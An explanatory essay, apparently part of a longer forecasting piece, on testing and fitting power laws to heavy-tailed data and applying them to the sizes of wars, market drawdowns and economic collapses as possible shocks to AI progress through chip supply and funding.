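A high p-value shows only that the data do not rule out a power law, and there may be too few data to rule out anything. In the paper's simulations, samples of 100 or fewer observations from lognormal and exponential distributions also passed the test on average. The twelve invented shocks lie so close to the fitted curve that their p-value would be near 1, but a quite different curve fits them almost as well.

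### Comparing the power law with other curves

The fourth step compares two fitted curves directly. The log-likelihood ratio is

R = Σ [ln p₁(x) − ln p₂(x)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two fitted densities. A positive R favours the first curve. Because R varies by chance, a test due to the economist Quang Vuong compares it with √n times the standard deviation of the individual terms. The p-value from this test is the chance of an R at least this far from zero if the two curves were equally good, so here a low p-value means that the sign of R can be trusted.

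For the twelve shocks, R is 7.7, which favours the power law over an exponential distribution. The p-value is 0.04, so even this small sample is enough to reject the exponential.

A lognormal is much harder to reject. Fitting the upper half of a lognormal with its median at the threshold gives a standard deviation of 1.61 on the natural-log scale. R is then only 0.66 in favour of the power law, with a p-value of about 0.5, which is too little evidence to choose between the two. If the median is also free to vary, the lognormal fits very slightly better than the power law.

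Real data often give the same result. Clauset and colleagues applied their procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen were consistent with one, including the intensity of wars and the size of American blackouts. But the test ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of files people downloaded from the web. The power law fit clearly better than every alternative only for the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*.

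A power law is a special case of a power law with an exponential cut-off, which falls away faster at very large sizes. The ordinary test does not apply to curves related in this way. The version with the cut-off always fits at least as well, so the test is whether it fits better by more than chance would explain. The cut-off version passed this test for almost a dozen of the 24 data sets.

### The Hill estimator and the number of tail observations

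Statisticians who study extremes often make the same calculation in a different form. They keep the k largest values and use the next largest as the threshold. Write X₁ for the largest value, X₂ for the second largest and so on. The Hill estimator is

H = (1/k) · Σ ln(Xᵢ / Xₖ₊₁), summed over the k largest values.

H estimates the shape parameter ξ, and 1/H is the maximum likelihood estimate of the tail exponent. Choosing k is therefore the same problem as choosing the threshold.

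To estimate the chance of exceeding some large size x, multiply the share of observations in the tail by the power law above the new threshold: (k/n) · (x/Xₖ₊₁)^(−a). For the twelve shocks this gives:

| Largest values used (k) | Threshold (hours) | Tail exponent a | Chance of losing a year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 0.71 | 0.54% |
| 5 | 24 | 0.77 | 0.44% |
| 7 | 17 | 0.80 | 0.39% |
| 9 | 13 | 0.82 | 0.36% |
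| 11 | 11 | 0.86 | 0.29% |

(The chance is per shock above 10 hours.)

These invented data are close to a power law throughout, yet the chance nearly doubles between k = 11 and k = 3. With real data, the choice of k can matter much more. Belzile and Davison compared rules for choosing k on 3,311 daily rainfall totals from Padua, recorded in the summers of 1878 to 2016. They estimated the 100-year return level, the daily rainfall expected to be exceeded once a century on average. One rule kept 10 observations and gave 114 millimetres, while another kept 548 and gave 348. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule kept 167 and gave 146.

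Researchers often plot the Hill estimate against k and pick a k from a stretch where the line is flat. The plots are often so jagged that two people would choose differently, so some researchers prefer a rule that needs no judgment. *Non-Normal Eigenvector Amplification in Multi-Dimensional Kesten Processes* (2025) replaces the Hill estimator with the procedure of Clauset and colleagues because that procedure chooses the threshold automatically.

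Statisticians have recently developed automatic rules for the Hill estimator too. Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025), in *Adaptive tail index estimation*, split the estimator's error into a random part and a bias. The random part shrinks as k grows, and a formula gives its size relative to ξ. The bias grows with k because less extreme observations are included, and its size is unknown. The best compromise is the largest k at which the bias is no bigger than the random part. Their rule searches a short list of candidates for a k that does nearly as well, without estimating the bias.

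The guarantee holds for any distribution whose tail approaches a power law, but only if the relative size of the random part is below one half. By the paper's simple upper bound, meeting that condition at 95% confidence takes about 65 tail observations for a single candidate k, or about 100 for a list of ten. The exact requirement is lower, but a dozen shocks would probably still be too few.

*Statistics of multivariate extremes under random censoring* (2026) uses another rule, which takes the smallest k beyond which the estimate moves by no more than a fixed multiple of its standard deviation. The paper deals with censored data, where some observations give only a lower limit. For example, the final severity of an ongoing war is at least what it has reached so far.

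No rule for choosing a threshold was best across all distributions in Belzile and Davison's simulations. They note that most data change gradually from ordinary values to extreme ones, so there is usually no correct threshold. They advise checking whether the quantity of interest, such as a return level, stays stable as the threshold changes, and not relying on the exponent alone. For shocks to AI progress, this means calculating the chance of the feared loss at several thresholds and reporting the range.

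### The dispute over how common power laws are

Newman's early survey, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, listed earthquakes, wars and personal fortunes among the things whose sizes appear to follow power laws. He later tested such data with Clauset and Shalizi, and they rejected the pure power law for Californian earthquakes and for the fortunes of the richest Americans.

Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter argued in *Science* in 2012 that most reported power laws lacked both statistical support and a known mechanism that would produce them. Even a good fit is weak evidence about the cause, because adding up many heavy-tailed quantities tends to produce a power-law tail whatever process lies behind them. They also wrote, citing Clauset and colleagues, that the "overwhelming majority" of reported power laws had failed statistical testing. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Power Laws* challenged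 that claim by pointing out that 17 of the 24 data sets in the cited paper had passed the goodness-of-fit test. Stumpf and Porter's claim is easier to defend if a power law must also beat every rival curve to pass, since it did so for only one data set.

The largest test so far, *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019), applied the four-step procedure to 928 network data sets. A network is scale-free if the number of links per node follows a power law. Only 4% of the data sets met the paper's strictest standard, and 49% showed no evidence of being scale-free even by loose standards, although many researchers had believed that most real networks are scale-free. The lognormal fitted better than the power law in 48% of cases and worse in 12%, and the other 40% were inconclusive.

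Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied to an early version of that paper. They objected that it looked for an exact power law above a threshold, which real data almost never follow. Extreme value theory uses a broader definition:

P(X > x) = ℓ(x) · x^(−a),

where ℓ(x) is a slowly varying function, one for which ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for any positive t. A constant qualifies, and so does a logarithm. The distribution can have any shape at small sizes as long as it approaches a power law at very large ones.

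They applied the Hill estimator and two others to 115 networks. They counted a network as following a power law if all three gave a shape parameter above 1/4, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. By this standard, 49% of the networks whose links have no direction followed a power law. Of the networks whose links have a direction, 24% followed a power law for both incoming and outgoing links, and 82% for at least one.

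Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can confirm or reject the broad definition, because the distribution could change its behaviour beyond the largest observation, however large the sample. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Broido and Clauset tested whether an exact curve describes the data, while Voitalov and colleagues estimated how heavy the tail would be if the observed pattern continued. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, similarly traces the dispute to two ideas of a network, as a finite set of data or as something that could grow without limit.

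Both methods assume that the observations are independent. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) warns that standard maximum likelihood tests can wrongly reject a power law when the observations are correlated. The same problem could affect records of shocks, since one war or crash can set off another.

### When the choice of curve matters for a forecast

Holme endorses a remark by Stumpf and Porter that knowing whether a distribution is heavy-tailed matters far more than knowing whether a power law fits it. That is good advice for forecasts within the range of past data, but it can fail badly beyond it. The power law and the half-lognormal above fit the twelve shocks about equally well, and they give these chances for a shock above the threshold:

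| Loss exceeds | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 21% | 27% |
| 120 hours | 12% | 12% |
| 600 hours (the largest in the data) | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| 2,190 hours (three months) | 0.95% | 0.08% |
| 8,760 hours (one year) | 0.29% | 0.003% |

Up to 120 hours, the choice between the lognormal and the power law hardly matters. At three months the chances they give differ by a factor of about 12, and at one year by a factor of more than 100. The lognormal has a mean of 69 hours, while the power law's mean is infinite. Clauset and colleagues warn that for earthquakes and meteor impacts, too, curves that look identical within the data can lead to enormously different forecasts outside it.

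The choice of curve matters less if shocks cannot be much larger than the largest on record, because the forecaster then has little need to extrapolate. If the data do not favour one curve, the forecaster can choose by considering how the shocks arise. Extreme value theory offers a more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, but a forecaster who uses it must still extrapolate beyond the largest observation.

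A forecaster who can't rule out either curve can average their predictions. With equal weights, the chance of losing a year's output is about 0.14%, which is half the power law's figure and more than 50 times the lognormal's. With only 10% of the weight on the power law, the chance is still 0.03%, and nearly all of it comes from the power law. Doubts about the power law therefore lower the estimated chance of a very large shock much less than switching to the lognormal would.

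## The record of wars

Since the 1940s, researchers have fitted power laws to the sizes of wars, and they still disagree about what the fits imply. The record gives forecasters evidence on how widely wars vary in size, how often very large ones occur, and how long it takes to detect a change in either, though the number of battle deaths in a war is a poor guide to how many chips would be lost.

### Richardson's two claims

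Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, collected data on what he called deadly quarrels, from murders to world wars. He claimed that the sizes of wars between states from 1820 to 1945 follow a power law, and that new wars begin as a Poisson process, at a constant average rate.

Both claims assume that the process is stationary. According to a University of Oslo blog post by the statistician Nils Lid Hjort, this means that the gaps between wars are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the sizes of wars are independent draws from another, and the gaps and sizes don't affect each other.

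*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) gives Richardson's density exponents as about 2.4 for quarrels with up to 1,000 deaths and 1.5 for larger ones. The second figure corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.5 and an infinite mean. Richardson concluded that the ups and downs in the record "might be merely random".

He worked without modern statistical methods, but later researchers reached similar results. In 2003 the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman found strong support for a power law in the interstate wars of 1820 to 1997. He also built a computer model of war and state formation that produced the same pattern.

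Clauset applied the procedure from the previous section to 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The list comes from the Correlates of War project, which includes a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. The median war caused 7,900 battle deaths, and the Second World War caused 16.6 million. The best threshold was 7,061 deaths, which left 51 wars in the tail and gave a density exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07. The p-value was 0.78, which is too high to reject a power law.

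A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The timing of wars passed the test for a constant rate more narrowly, with a p-value of 0.13, just above the usual cut-off of 0.1.

Some published exponents for war are much higher, but they describe the deaths in single attacks and battles within a war. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (Abdou and Johnson, 2026) reports density exponents mostly between 2.5 and 3.5 for such events. With an exponent of 2.5, only 0.1% of events above the threshold are at least 100 times its size, compared with 8.7% for whole wars.

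### The chance of another world war

Clauset estimates a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or about one such war every 161 years on average. The formula for combining a rate with a severity gives a similar answer. There were 51 wars above the threshold of 7,061 battle deaths in 181 years, or 0.28 a year. The fraction at least as large as the Second World War should be (16,634,907 / 7,061)^(−0.53), or 1.6%. That makes 0.46 such wars per century and a 37% chance of at least one.

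Clauset's figure is higher, probably because he refitted the model to many resampled versions of the data and averaged the results. Samples with a heavy tail raise the average more than samples with a light tail lower it. For example, the 37% becomes 55% if the exponent is one standard error lower, and 23% if it is one standard error higher.

Counting wars directly gives almost the same number as Clauset's model. One war of this size in 181 years implies a 1 − e^(−100/181), or 42%, chance of at least one per century. But because the estimate rests on a single war, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 95%. The power law narrows this range by using data from 50 other wars, but it assumes that small and large wars follow the same curve.

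### Whether war changed after 1945

No war since 1945 has come close to the size of the two world wars. Historians call this period the long peace, and their explanations for it include nuclear weapons, trade, alliances and the spread of democracy. If the process that produces wars has changed, a forecaster should give the earlier record less weight.

Clauset tested this by simulation. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter of the record, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. He kept the starting years of all 95 wars, replaced the size of each with a random draw from the 95 actual sizes, and repeated this many times. Any trend in war size in these simulated histories is therefore due to chance.

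| Period | Large wars begun | Average time between them (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 |

In 62% of the artificial histories, some 64-year stretch had five or fewer large wars, as 1940 to 2003 did. Even the violence of the two world wars was not very unusual, since 11% of the histories had at least ten large wars within 27 years.

He then asked how long the peace would have to last to count as evidence of a change. He extended the artificial histories beyond 2003 at the historical rate of new wars, and assumed that real large wars would keep occurring once every 12.8 years. After about another 100 years, 95% of the artificial histories had more large wars than the extended record. Even with no real large wars after 2003, they would reach that 95% level only a few decades sooner.

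A rough calculation shows why it takes so long. The whole record averages one large war every 7.5 years, so about 8.5 would be expected between 1940 and 2003, but there were only 5. A Poisson count with a mean of 8.5 has a standard deviation of √8.5, or 2.9, so the shortfall is only 1.2 standard deviations. After another century at the 1940–2003 pace, there would be 13 large wars against an expected 22, a shortfall of 1.9 standard deviations, which would be just enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

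Clauset concludes that a change is possible but cannot have been dramatic. Cirillo and Taleb found no change in a record that goes back to the first century.

#### Evidence for a change

The economist Michael Spagat and the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that nobody should conclude war has not changed without directly comparing the periods before and after the Second World War. Clauset's own counts allow a simple version of this comparison. Of the 56 wars that began before 1940, 19 (34%) were large, compared with 5 of the 39 (13%) that began later. If the period made no difference, five or fewer of the 24 large wars would fall in the later period only about 2% of the time.

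The 2% is compatible with Clauset's 62%, which is the chance of a similar lull at any point in the record, while the 2% applies to one particular dividing year. People chose that year after seeing how violent the preceding decades were, which makes 2% too low. Someone who had good reasons in 1945 to expect fewer large wars, such as the atomic bomb, could adjust the 2% upward by less.

Several studies have found a change using more careful methods. Spagat and Stijn van Weezel compared large wars before and after 1945 or 1950, and rejected the hypothesis of no change for some definitions of a large war but not others. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds some evidence of a decline from 1947 onwards. Hjort estimated that the most likely date of a change in the sizes of wars was 1965. With Céline Cunen and Håvard Nygård, he developed this work into *Statistical Sightings of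 Better Angels* (2020), which also finds evidence of a change.

Fagan and colleagues estimated the number of changes from the data rather than fixing it in advance. They ordered the wars by starting date and looked for the best places to cut the sequence so that war sizes within each piece followed one distribution. Every additional cut improves the fit, so they added a penalty for each. They had first tested the available methods on artificial power-law data with one known change, and most gave the wrong number of changes. They therefore combined the two best methods and had high confidence in a change only if both detected it.

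In the full Correlates of War data, they found one change just before the First World War and another just after the Second. Kristian Gleditsch's data set gave broadly similar dates, but less clearly. They found no change in wars between non-state groups, which is some reassurance that the method does not find changes everywhere.

Unlike Clauset's data, theirs include civil and colonial wars. They also ignored the time between wars, so their results concern only size. But the dates fit the table above. Large wars were about as rare in the 91 years before 1914 as in the 64 years after 1939, and more common in between. The evidence for an unusually violent early 20th century is therefore better than the evidence for an unusually peaceful period since.

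Excluding the years 1914 to 1939 lowers the rate of large wars from one every 7.5 years to one every 11. A forecaster who uses the lower rate assumes that whatever caused the world wars has gone, which the statistics cannot show.

#### Doubts about the power law

Spagat and colleagues also question whether war sizes follow a power law. They refitted Clauset's data and got nearly the same exponent, 1.51, but Vuong's test could not distinguish the power law from a lognormal. They then fitted many curves to the whole record, including the small wars. A generalized gamma distribution ranked first, the power law eleventh and the lognormal thirteenth.

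That ranking is not a fair test of the power law, because Clauset applies it only to wars above the threshold. The tie with the lognormal is the more serious problem. The choice between the two distributions matters little for a war the size of the Second World War, which is within the data, but a great deal for a war ten times larger.

The power law could also have changed without anyone noticing. Fewer than 20 of the wars since 1945 exceed Clauset's threshold, so an exponent fitted to them alone would have a standard error of about 0.13. A rise in the exponent from 1.53 to 1.70 would be hard to detect, but it would cut the chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War from 37% to 12%, if the rate of wars stayed the same.

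### Dividing by world population

Some researchers divide the deaths in each war by the number of people alive at the time. This approximates a person's risk of dying in the war, which is why Pinker prefers it. It also makes recent wars look smaller. The world's population has grown from about 2.3 billion in 1940 to about 8.3 billion now, so a war today would have to kill 60 million people in battle to match the share killed in the Second World War. If Clauset's power law holds for absolute numbers, the chance of a war that large is about 21% per century, compared with 37% for one with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

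Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes that deaths grow in proportion to population. On that assumption, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has grown so much in 200 years that dividing by it nearly always shows a decline, even if nothing about war has changed. Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states that could fight each other creates a similar problem. Four times as many states make about 16 times as many pairs, so the rate per pair falls steeply even if the number of wars stays the same.

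However, a constant number of deaths in a growing population means each person is safer. The better measure depends on the purpose. A forecaster of AI progress wants to know how often a war is large enough to draw in the countries that make and use most chips, and there is no obvious reason for that to depend on world population.

The choice also matters less to the dispute than it may seem. Fagan and colleagues ran their analysis both ways and found the changes around 1910 and 1950 each time. In the Correlates of War data, dividing by population added possible changes in 1883 and 1994, but the two methods agreed less well.

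### Wars since 2003

Clauset's data end with the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The largest interstate war since then is between Russia and Ukraine. According to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026), it killed about 77,700 people on the Russian side and 14,000 on the Ukrainian side in 2025. That year's deaths were more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war.

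The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) recorded eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. *Conflict trends*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), counts four in 2024. UCDP also recorded about 244,600 deaths from organized violence in 2025, the highest total since the Rwandan genocide in 1994. Some of the rise came from attacks on civilians, which killed about 76,500 people, more than five times as many as the year before (Gunnarsson 2026, *UCDP*). Much of that increase was in Sudan.

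The count of eight uses a much lower threshold than Clauset's, so it doesn't by itself show that the long peace has ended. UCDP includes a conflict once it has caused 25 battle deaths in a year, which means the brief clashes between Thailand and Cambodia count as much as the war in Ukraine.

If Ukraine is the only large interstate war to begin between 2004 and 2025, there have been six since 1940, or one every 14 years, which is slightly slower than the pace Clauset extrapolated. Counting the Tigray war would make it seven, but that was mainly a civil war. The average rate for the whole record implies about three large wars in the 22 years from 2004 to 2025, with a 21% chance of one or none. The years since 2003 are therefore little help in deciding whether war has changed, though they make it harder to argue that large wars between states have ended.

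### How wars become large

A war can become large by starting with intense fighting, by lasting a long time, or by escalating. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied which of these matters most, using estimates of yearly battle deaths in 299 civil wars and 22 wars between states from 1946 to 2008.

For each war they calculated escalation factors, the deaths in one year divided by the deaths in the year before. A factor of 2 means that deaths doubled. If x₁ is the number of deaths in the first year and m₁, m₂ and so on are the factors, the total is

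X = x₁ · (1 + m₁ + m₁m₂ + m₁m₂m₃ + …).

Because the factors multiply, one large factor can make a single year deadlier than all the earlier years combined. A war that kills 10,000 people a year for three years kills 30,000. If deaths instead double in the second year and rise tenfold in the third, the total is 230,000, and 87% of the deaths occur in the third year.

The factors varied widely. In any further year of war, deaths had about a 10% chance of at least doubling and a 1% chance of rising at least tenfold. Falls of the same size were about as likely. This is a problem for theories in which fighting brings the sides closer to a settlement by showing each how strong the other is, because such theories predict that most wars should calm down. The factor was exactly 1 in 44% of cases, but that is probably an artifact, since for many wars the compilers had only a total for several years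 and divided it evenly among those years.

A war's length accounted for little of the variation in deaths across civil and interstate wars together (r² = 0.15), partly because the data mix long, small civil wars with shorter, larger interstate ones. Among interstate wars alone, the link was moderate (r² = 0.45).

#### Why wars between states can keep growing

Civil wars and interstate wars had similar escalation factors overall, but civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to become less deadly the next year. Interstate wars showed no such tendency and were as likely to escalate further as to de-escalate, however large they had become.

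They suggest that states can keep a war growing because they can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies. A rebel group usually has access to less money and fewer recruits, and a civil war can only draw on the population of one country. Foreign support may remove these limits, as in Afghanistan in the 1980s.

To test whether escalation could explain the sizes of wars, the researchers simulated wars with and without it. For civil wars, they drew the length, first year's deaths and escalation factors at random from the real data. The sizes simulated with escalation closely matched the real ones, but the simulations without it produced too few medium-sized wars.

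The evidence for interstate wars is weaker. Clauset and colleagues had only 97 escalation factors from 18 wars, so they borrowed the factors from civil wars and removed the tendency of large wars to calm down. They also made the first year 20 times deadlier. This model came close to the sizes of the 95 wars since 1823 but produced slightly too few of the very largest, and a version with faster escalation fitted better. With so many adjustments, a good fit shows only that escalation could have produced Richardson's power law. The version of the paper that *Science Advances* published in August 2026 therefore calls escalation a "plausible mechanism".

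### Forecasting a war already under way

Under a power law, a new war's death toll so far gives a lower limit on its final size but little idea of an upper one, though it is what people usually judge the war by. With Clauset's exponent, a war between states that has just passed 10,000 battle deaths still has a 30% chance of passing 100,000 and a 9% chance of passing a million.

Yearly data allow a more specific forecast. Clauset and colleagues started from a war's deaths in the latest year and used past wars to set the chance that it would continue for another year. If it did, they multiplied the deaths by a randomly drawn escalation factor. Repeating this many times gives a range of final sizes.

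They did this for three civil wars under way in 2008, in Turkey, Ethiopia and Myanmar, and the ranges were very wide. They also simulated imaginary civil wars in four large countries. The most common outcome was about 50,000 deaths in China or India and about 10,000 in the United States or Nigeria, but most results fell between 1,000 and a million. Wars between states should be even harder to predict because, unlike civil wars, they don't tend to calm down once they are large.

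A forecaster can narrow the range with information that is not in the model, such as ceasefire talks, the state of each army or the chance that an ally will join. But a quiet first year is not strong evidence that a war will stay small.

### From battle deaths to AI inputs

The exponent of 1.53 applies only to deaths. No formula converts deaths into lost chips, so a forecaster should not use the exponent to estimate the share of chip supply lost or the years of delay.

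The length of wars is more useful, because a complete stop in new chip supply delays growth in computing power by as long as the stop lasts, and a war over Taiwan could stop production at least until the fighting ended. In Clauset's data, 79% of interstate wars ended within two years, and the longest lasted 11 years. These figures are only a starting point, since damaged plants could stay shut after a war and a blockade could end before the war does.

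The rate of great wars may carry over too. A war on the scale of the Second World War would almost certainly involve some of the countries that make chips or the equipment for them. Clauset's 43% per century equals about 5.5% per decade. The postwar data cannot rule out the 1.70 exponent, which would lower the figure to about 1.2%. Both figures cover only the largest wars, so the chance of any war that cuts the chip supply must be higher.

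The rate for the whole world does not give the rate for one pair of countries. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, measured the time from the end of one conflict between two states to the start of their next. They collected 2,369 gaps from 1816 to 2014, counting threats and shows of force as conflicts along with wars. Gaps between 250 days and 55 years long followed a power law with a density exponent of about 1.3.

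Under that power law, the chance of a new conflict falls as the quiet continues, whereas in a Poisson process it stays the same. For gaps in that range, the chance of ending within the next year is about 27% after one quiet year and 7% after ten. Both figures are too high for a typical pair of states, because the data leave out pairs that never fought again. Most of the conflicts were also far short of war.

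This is consistent with Richardson's claim about timing. If many pairs of states come into conflict independently, the combined sequence looks close to a Poisson process even when each pair's own conflicts come in clusters. But the chance of a war between China and Taiwan also depends on the time since their last clash, so someone estimating it cannot just take a share of the world's average rate.

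## The record of market crashes and economic collapses

A financial crash can slow AI by cutting off the capital that pays for chips and data centers. Forecasters have far more data on markets than on wars. Clauset's record covers 95 wars, while a study of share prices can include tens of millions of price changes. Most of those changes span only minutes or days, but a loss of funding has to last much longer to delay AI.

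### Price changes over minutes and days

Louis Bachelier proposed in 1900 that price changes follow a normal distribution. Mandelbrot (1963), in *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, showed that changes in cotton prices do not. He compared daily changes from 1900 to 1905 and from 1944 to 1958 with monthly changes from 1880 to 1940. All three distributions had the same shape and differed only in scale, and a tail exponent of about 1.7 fitted them well. An exponent that low implies an infinite variance, which would explain why the variance he measured did not converge as he added more data.

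Larger data sets gave a thinner tail. *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* (Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues, 1998) studied about 40 million five-minute price changes in the shares of 1,000 large American companies. Between 2 and 100 standard deviations, the changes followed a power law with a tail exponent of 2.84 for falls and 3.1 for rises, which corresponds to a density exponent of about 4. *Scaling of the distribution of fluctuations of financial market indices* (Gopikrishnan, Plerou and colleagues) also found tail exponents near 3 for daily changes in the main share indexes of the United States, Japan and Hong Kong.

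The choice of threshold may explain Mandelbrot's lower figure. When Gopikrishnan and colleagues fitted only changes between half and three standard deviations, they got an exponent of 1.6 to 1.7, close to his result. Mandelbrot had only about 2,000 observations, so only a few can have been larger than three standard deviations. In *Financial Return Distributions*, Watorek, Kwapień and Drożdż (2021) offer another explanation, which is that trading has sped up so much that patterns once visible over days now appear within minutes. In prices from 2017 to 2020, they found that an exponent of 3 was still a good reference for intervals of up to a few minutes.

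With a tail exponent of 3, both the mean and the variance are finite. About 0.1% of price changes above the threshold are more than ten times its size, compared with 30% of wars.

The economist Xavier Gabaix, working with Gopikrishnan and others, proposed a reason for the number 3. Suppose that the volume of trading, V, has a tail exponent of 1.5 and that trades move the price in proportion to the square root of V. Then, leaving out constants,

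P(√V > x) = P(V > x²) = (x²)^(−1.5) = x^(−3).

Watorek and colleagues report a strong objection from Doyne Farmer and Fabrizio Lillo, who argue that the effect of a trade on the price differs between markets and even between shares, and that trading volumes do not follow a power law. Some assets also have quite different exponents, so Watorek and colleagues consider an exponent of 3 a useful reference value and not a law. The exact value matters little here, because an exponent of 2.5 or 4 would still mean a much thinner tail than that of wars.

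### Why long falls need separate treatment

The exponent for daily changes does not give the chance of a fall that lasts for months. If price changes were independent and had a finite variance, their sum over a long period would approach a normal distribution, and a very large fall over that period would be almost impossible. The sums of real price changes approach a normal distribution slowly. Gopikrishnan and colleagues found that the American index kept its power-law tail for changes over up to about four days. When they shuffled the one-minute changes into random order, the tail disappeared at much shorter periods. The order matters because large changes come in clusters, and a turbulent period can last for months.

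A drawdown is the whole fall from a local peak to the next low, however long it takes. In *Large Stock Market Price Drawdowns Are Outliers*, Johansen and Sornette give the example of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 3.8%, 2.4%, 4.6% and 22.6% on four consecutive trading days, or 30.7% in all. They calculated that if daily losses were independent and followed an exponential distribution, the chance of that sequence would be about 10^−23.

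Most of that improbability comes from assuming an exponential distribution, not from assuming independence. Under the exponential, a one-day loss of 22.6% would occur less than once in a trillion years. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 3, such a loss is about 120 times rarer than one of 4.6%. A 4.6% loss occurs once in six years by Johansen and Sornette's figures, so the larger loss would occur about once in 700 years.

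Their wider claim rests on drawdowns in share indexes, currencies, gold and 29 American companies. An exponential, or a slightly heavier-tailed variant called a stretched exponential, fitted about 98% of them, but the largest were more common than the fit predicted. Sornette's *Critical Market Crashes* reports that falls beyond ten standard deviations were about ten times too common. He concludes that the largest falls form a separate class and need a special mechanism, such as selling that triggers more selling. He later named such events dragon-kings.

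Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, tested this on 1,543 drawdowns from 1971 to 2000 in the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies. When they fitted a stretched exponential to all the drawdowns, nearly all of the largest 10% were larger than the curve predicted. They then fitted it only to the largest 10%, leaving out the top 1% so that the most extreme falls could not influence the curve. Even those falls lay within the range expected from the new fit. They concluded that whether a crash is an outlier depends on which curve is used.

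Sornette and Ouillon's *Dragon-kings* (2012) interprets the same result differently, arguing that if large falls follow a different curve from small ones, a different mechanism must be producing them. This inference is invalid because many distributions change shape gradually between ordinary and extreme values. Under either interpretation, the advice to a forecaster is to fit the tail separately.

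Filimonov and Sornette (2014), in the later paper *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns*, have better evidence because they compare drawdowns with a power law instead of an exponential. They studied futures on share indexes at 30-second intervals from 2005 to 2011, and ignored small rises that would otherwise split one fall into two. In their example, a rise of 0.01% in the middle of a ten-day fall of 40% would turn it into two falls of 20%. The drawdowns had thinner power-law tails than individual price changes did, but a few of the largest lay well beyond the power law, including the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Each of these falls took place within a single trading day, so they are a poor guide to how long investors might stop funding AI.

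Even with this correction, a drawdown ends at the first substantial rise. The Nasdaq Composite fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, with many rallies on the way down. That fall appears in a list of drawdowns as many smaller ones, even though a prolonged fall of this kind could leave AI companies short of money.

### Collapses in national output and consumption

Barro and Jin avoided the problem by measuring each fall from its peak to its lowest point in annual data. In *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (2011), they used GDP per person in 36 countries and consumption per person in 24, with series that begin between 1870 and 1914 and end in 2006. They counted every fall of at least 10% (9.5% before rounding) and found 157 in GDP and 99 in consumption. The average fall was about 20% and took about three and a half years. In any year outside a collapse, a country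 had a 3.8% chance of entering one, which works out at about three per century.

They fitted power laws to z, the factor by which output or consumption shrinks. A single power law gave tail exponents of 6.86 for GDP and 6.27 for consumption, but it predicted too few of the largest collapses. They therefore used two power laws joined at a cutoff, which they estimated from the data. For GDP, the cutoff was a fall of 32%, with 21 collapses above it. For consumption it was 27.5%, with 22 above it. The tail became much heavier above the cutoff:

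| | Density exponent (2009 version) | 95% interval | Tail exponent (2011 version) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 4.53 | 3.39–7.07 | 3.53 | 2.39–6.07 |
| Consumption | 5.16 | 3.66–7.14 | 4.16 | 2.66–6.14 |

The summary of the first version, Barro and Jin (2009), gives an exponent near 5, while the 2011 summary gives one around 4. The figures differ only because α denotes the density exponent in the first version and the tail exponent, which is exactly 1 lower, in the second. A reader who took the first version's GDP figure of 4.53 as the tail exponent would understate the chance of a 90% collapse by a factor of nearly seven.

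The intervals are wide because so few collapses lie above the cutoffs. Falls in GDP of 32% or more began at a rate of 0.46% per country per year. With a tail exponent of 3.53, a given country would lose at least half its GDP about once in 650 years, and at least 90% about once in 190,000 years. The estimate for a 90% loss ranges from once in 21,000 years at the lower end of the exponent's interval to once in 25 million years at the upper end. When Barro and Jin counted only falls of about 15% or more, the estimated exponent for GDP rose from 3.53 to 4.77, but its interval barely changed.

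Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because one war can cause collapses in many countries at once. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua, 2011) extended the GDP data to 40 countries and counted 183 collapses, of which 25 are associated with the Second World War. Those 25 are not independent evidence about how large a collapse can be.

### Whether downturns have a thinner tail than wars

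In *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson used the 2009 estimates to argue that downturns do not threaten humanity's survival. He noted that most of the expected harm from wars, epidemics and earthquakes comes from the very largest ones. He wrote that a long tail needs an exponent of 2 or less, while Barro and Jin's was near 5. Both numbers are density exponents, so they can be compared directly, and even the lower ends of Barro and Jin's intervals are well above 2.

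The post is wrong to treat downturns and wars as separate events, since wars caused many of the largest collapses in output. GDP per person fell by 74% in Germany to its low point in 1946, by 62% in Russia during the First World War and the civil war that followed, and by 50% in China between 1936 and 1946. The worst American collapse was 29%, in the Great Depression. Very large falls can also happen in peacetime, as in Russia, where GDP per person fell by 48% between 1989 and 1998. But if the tail for national economies is thin, that is partly because wars reduce output per person less than their death tolls might suggest.

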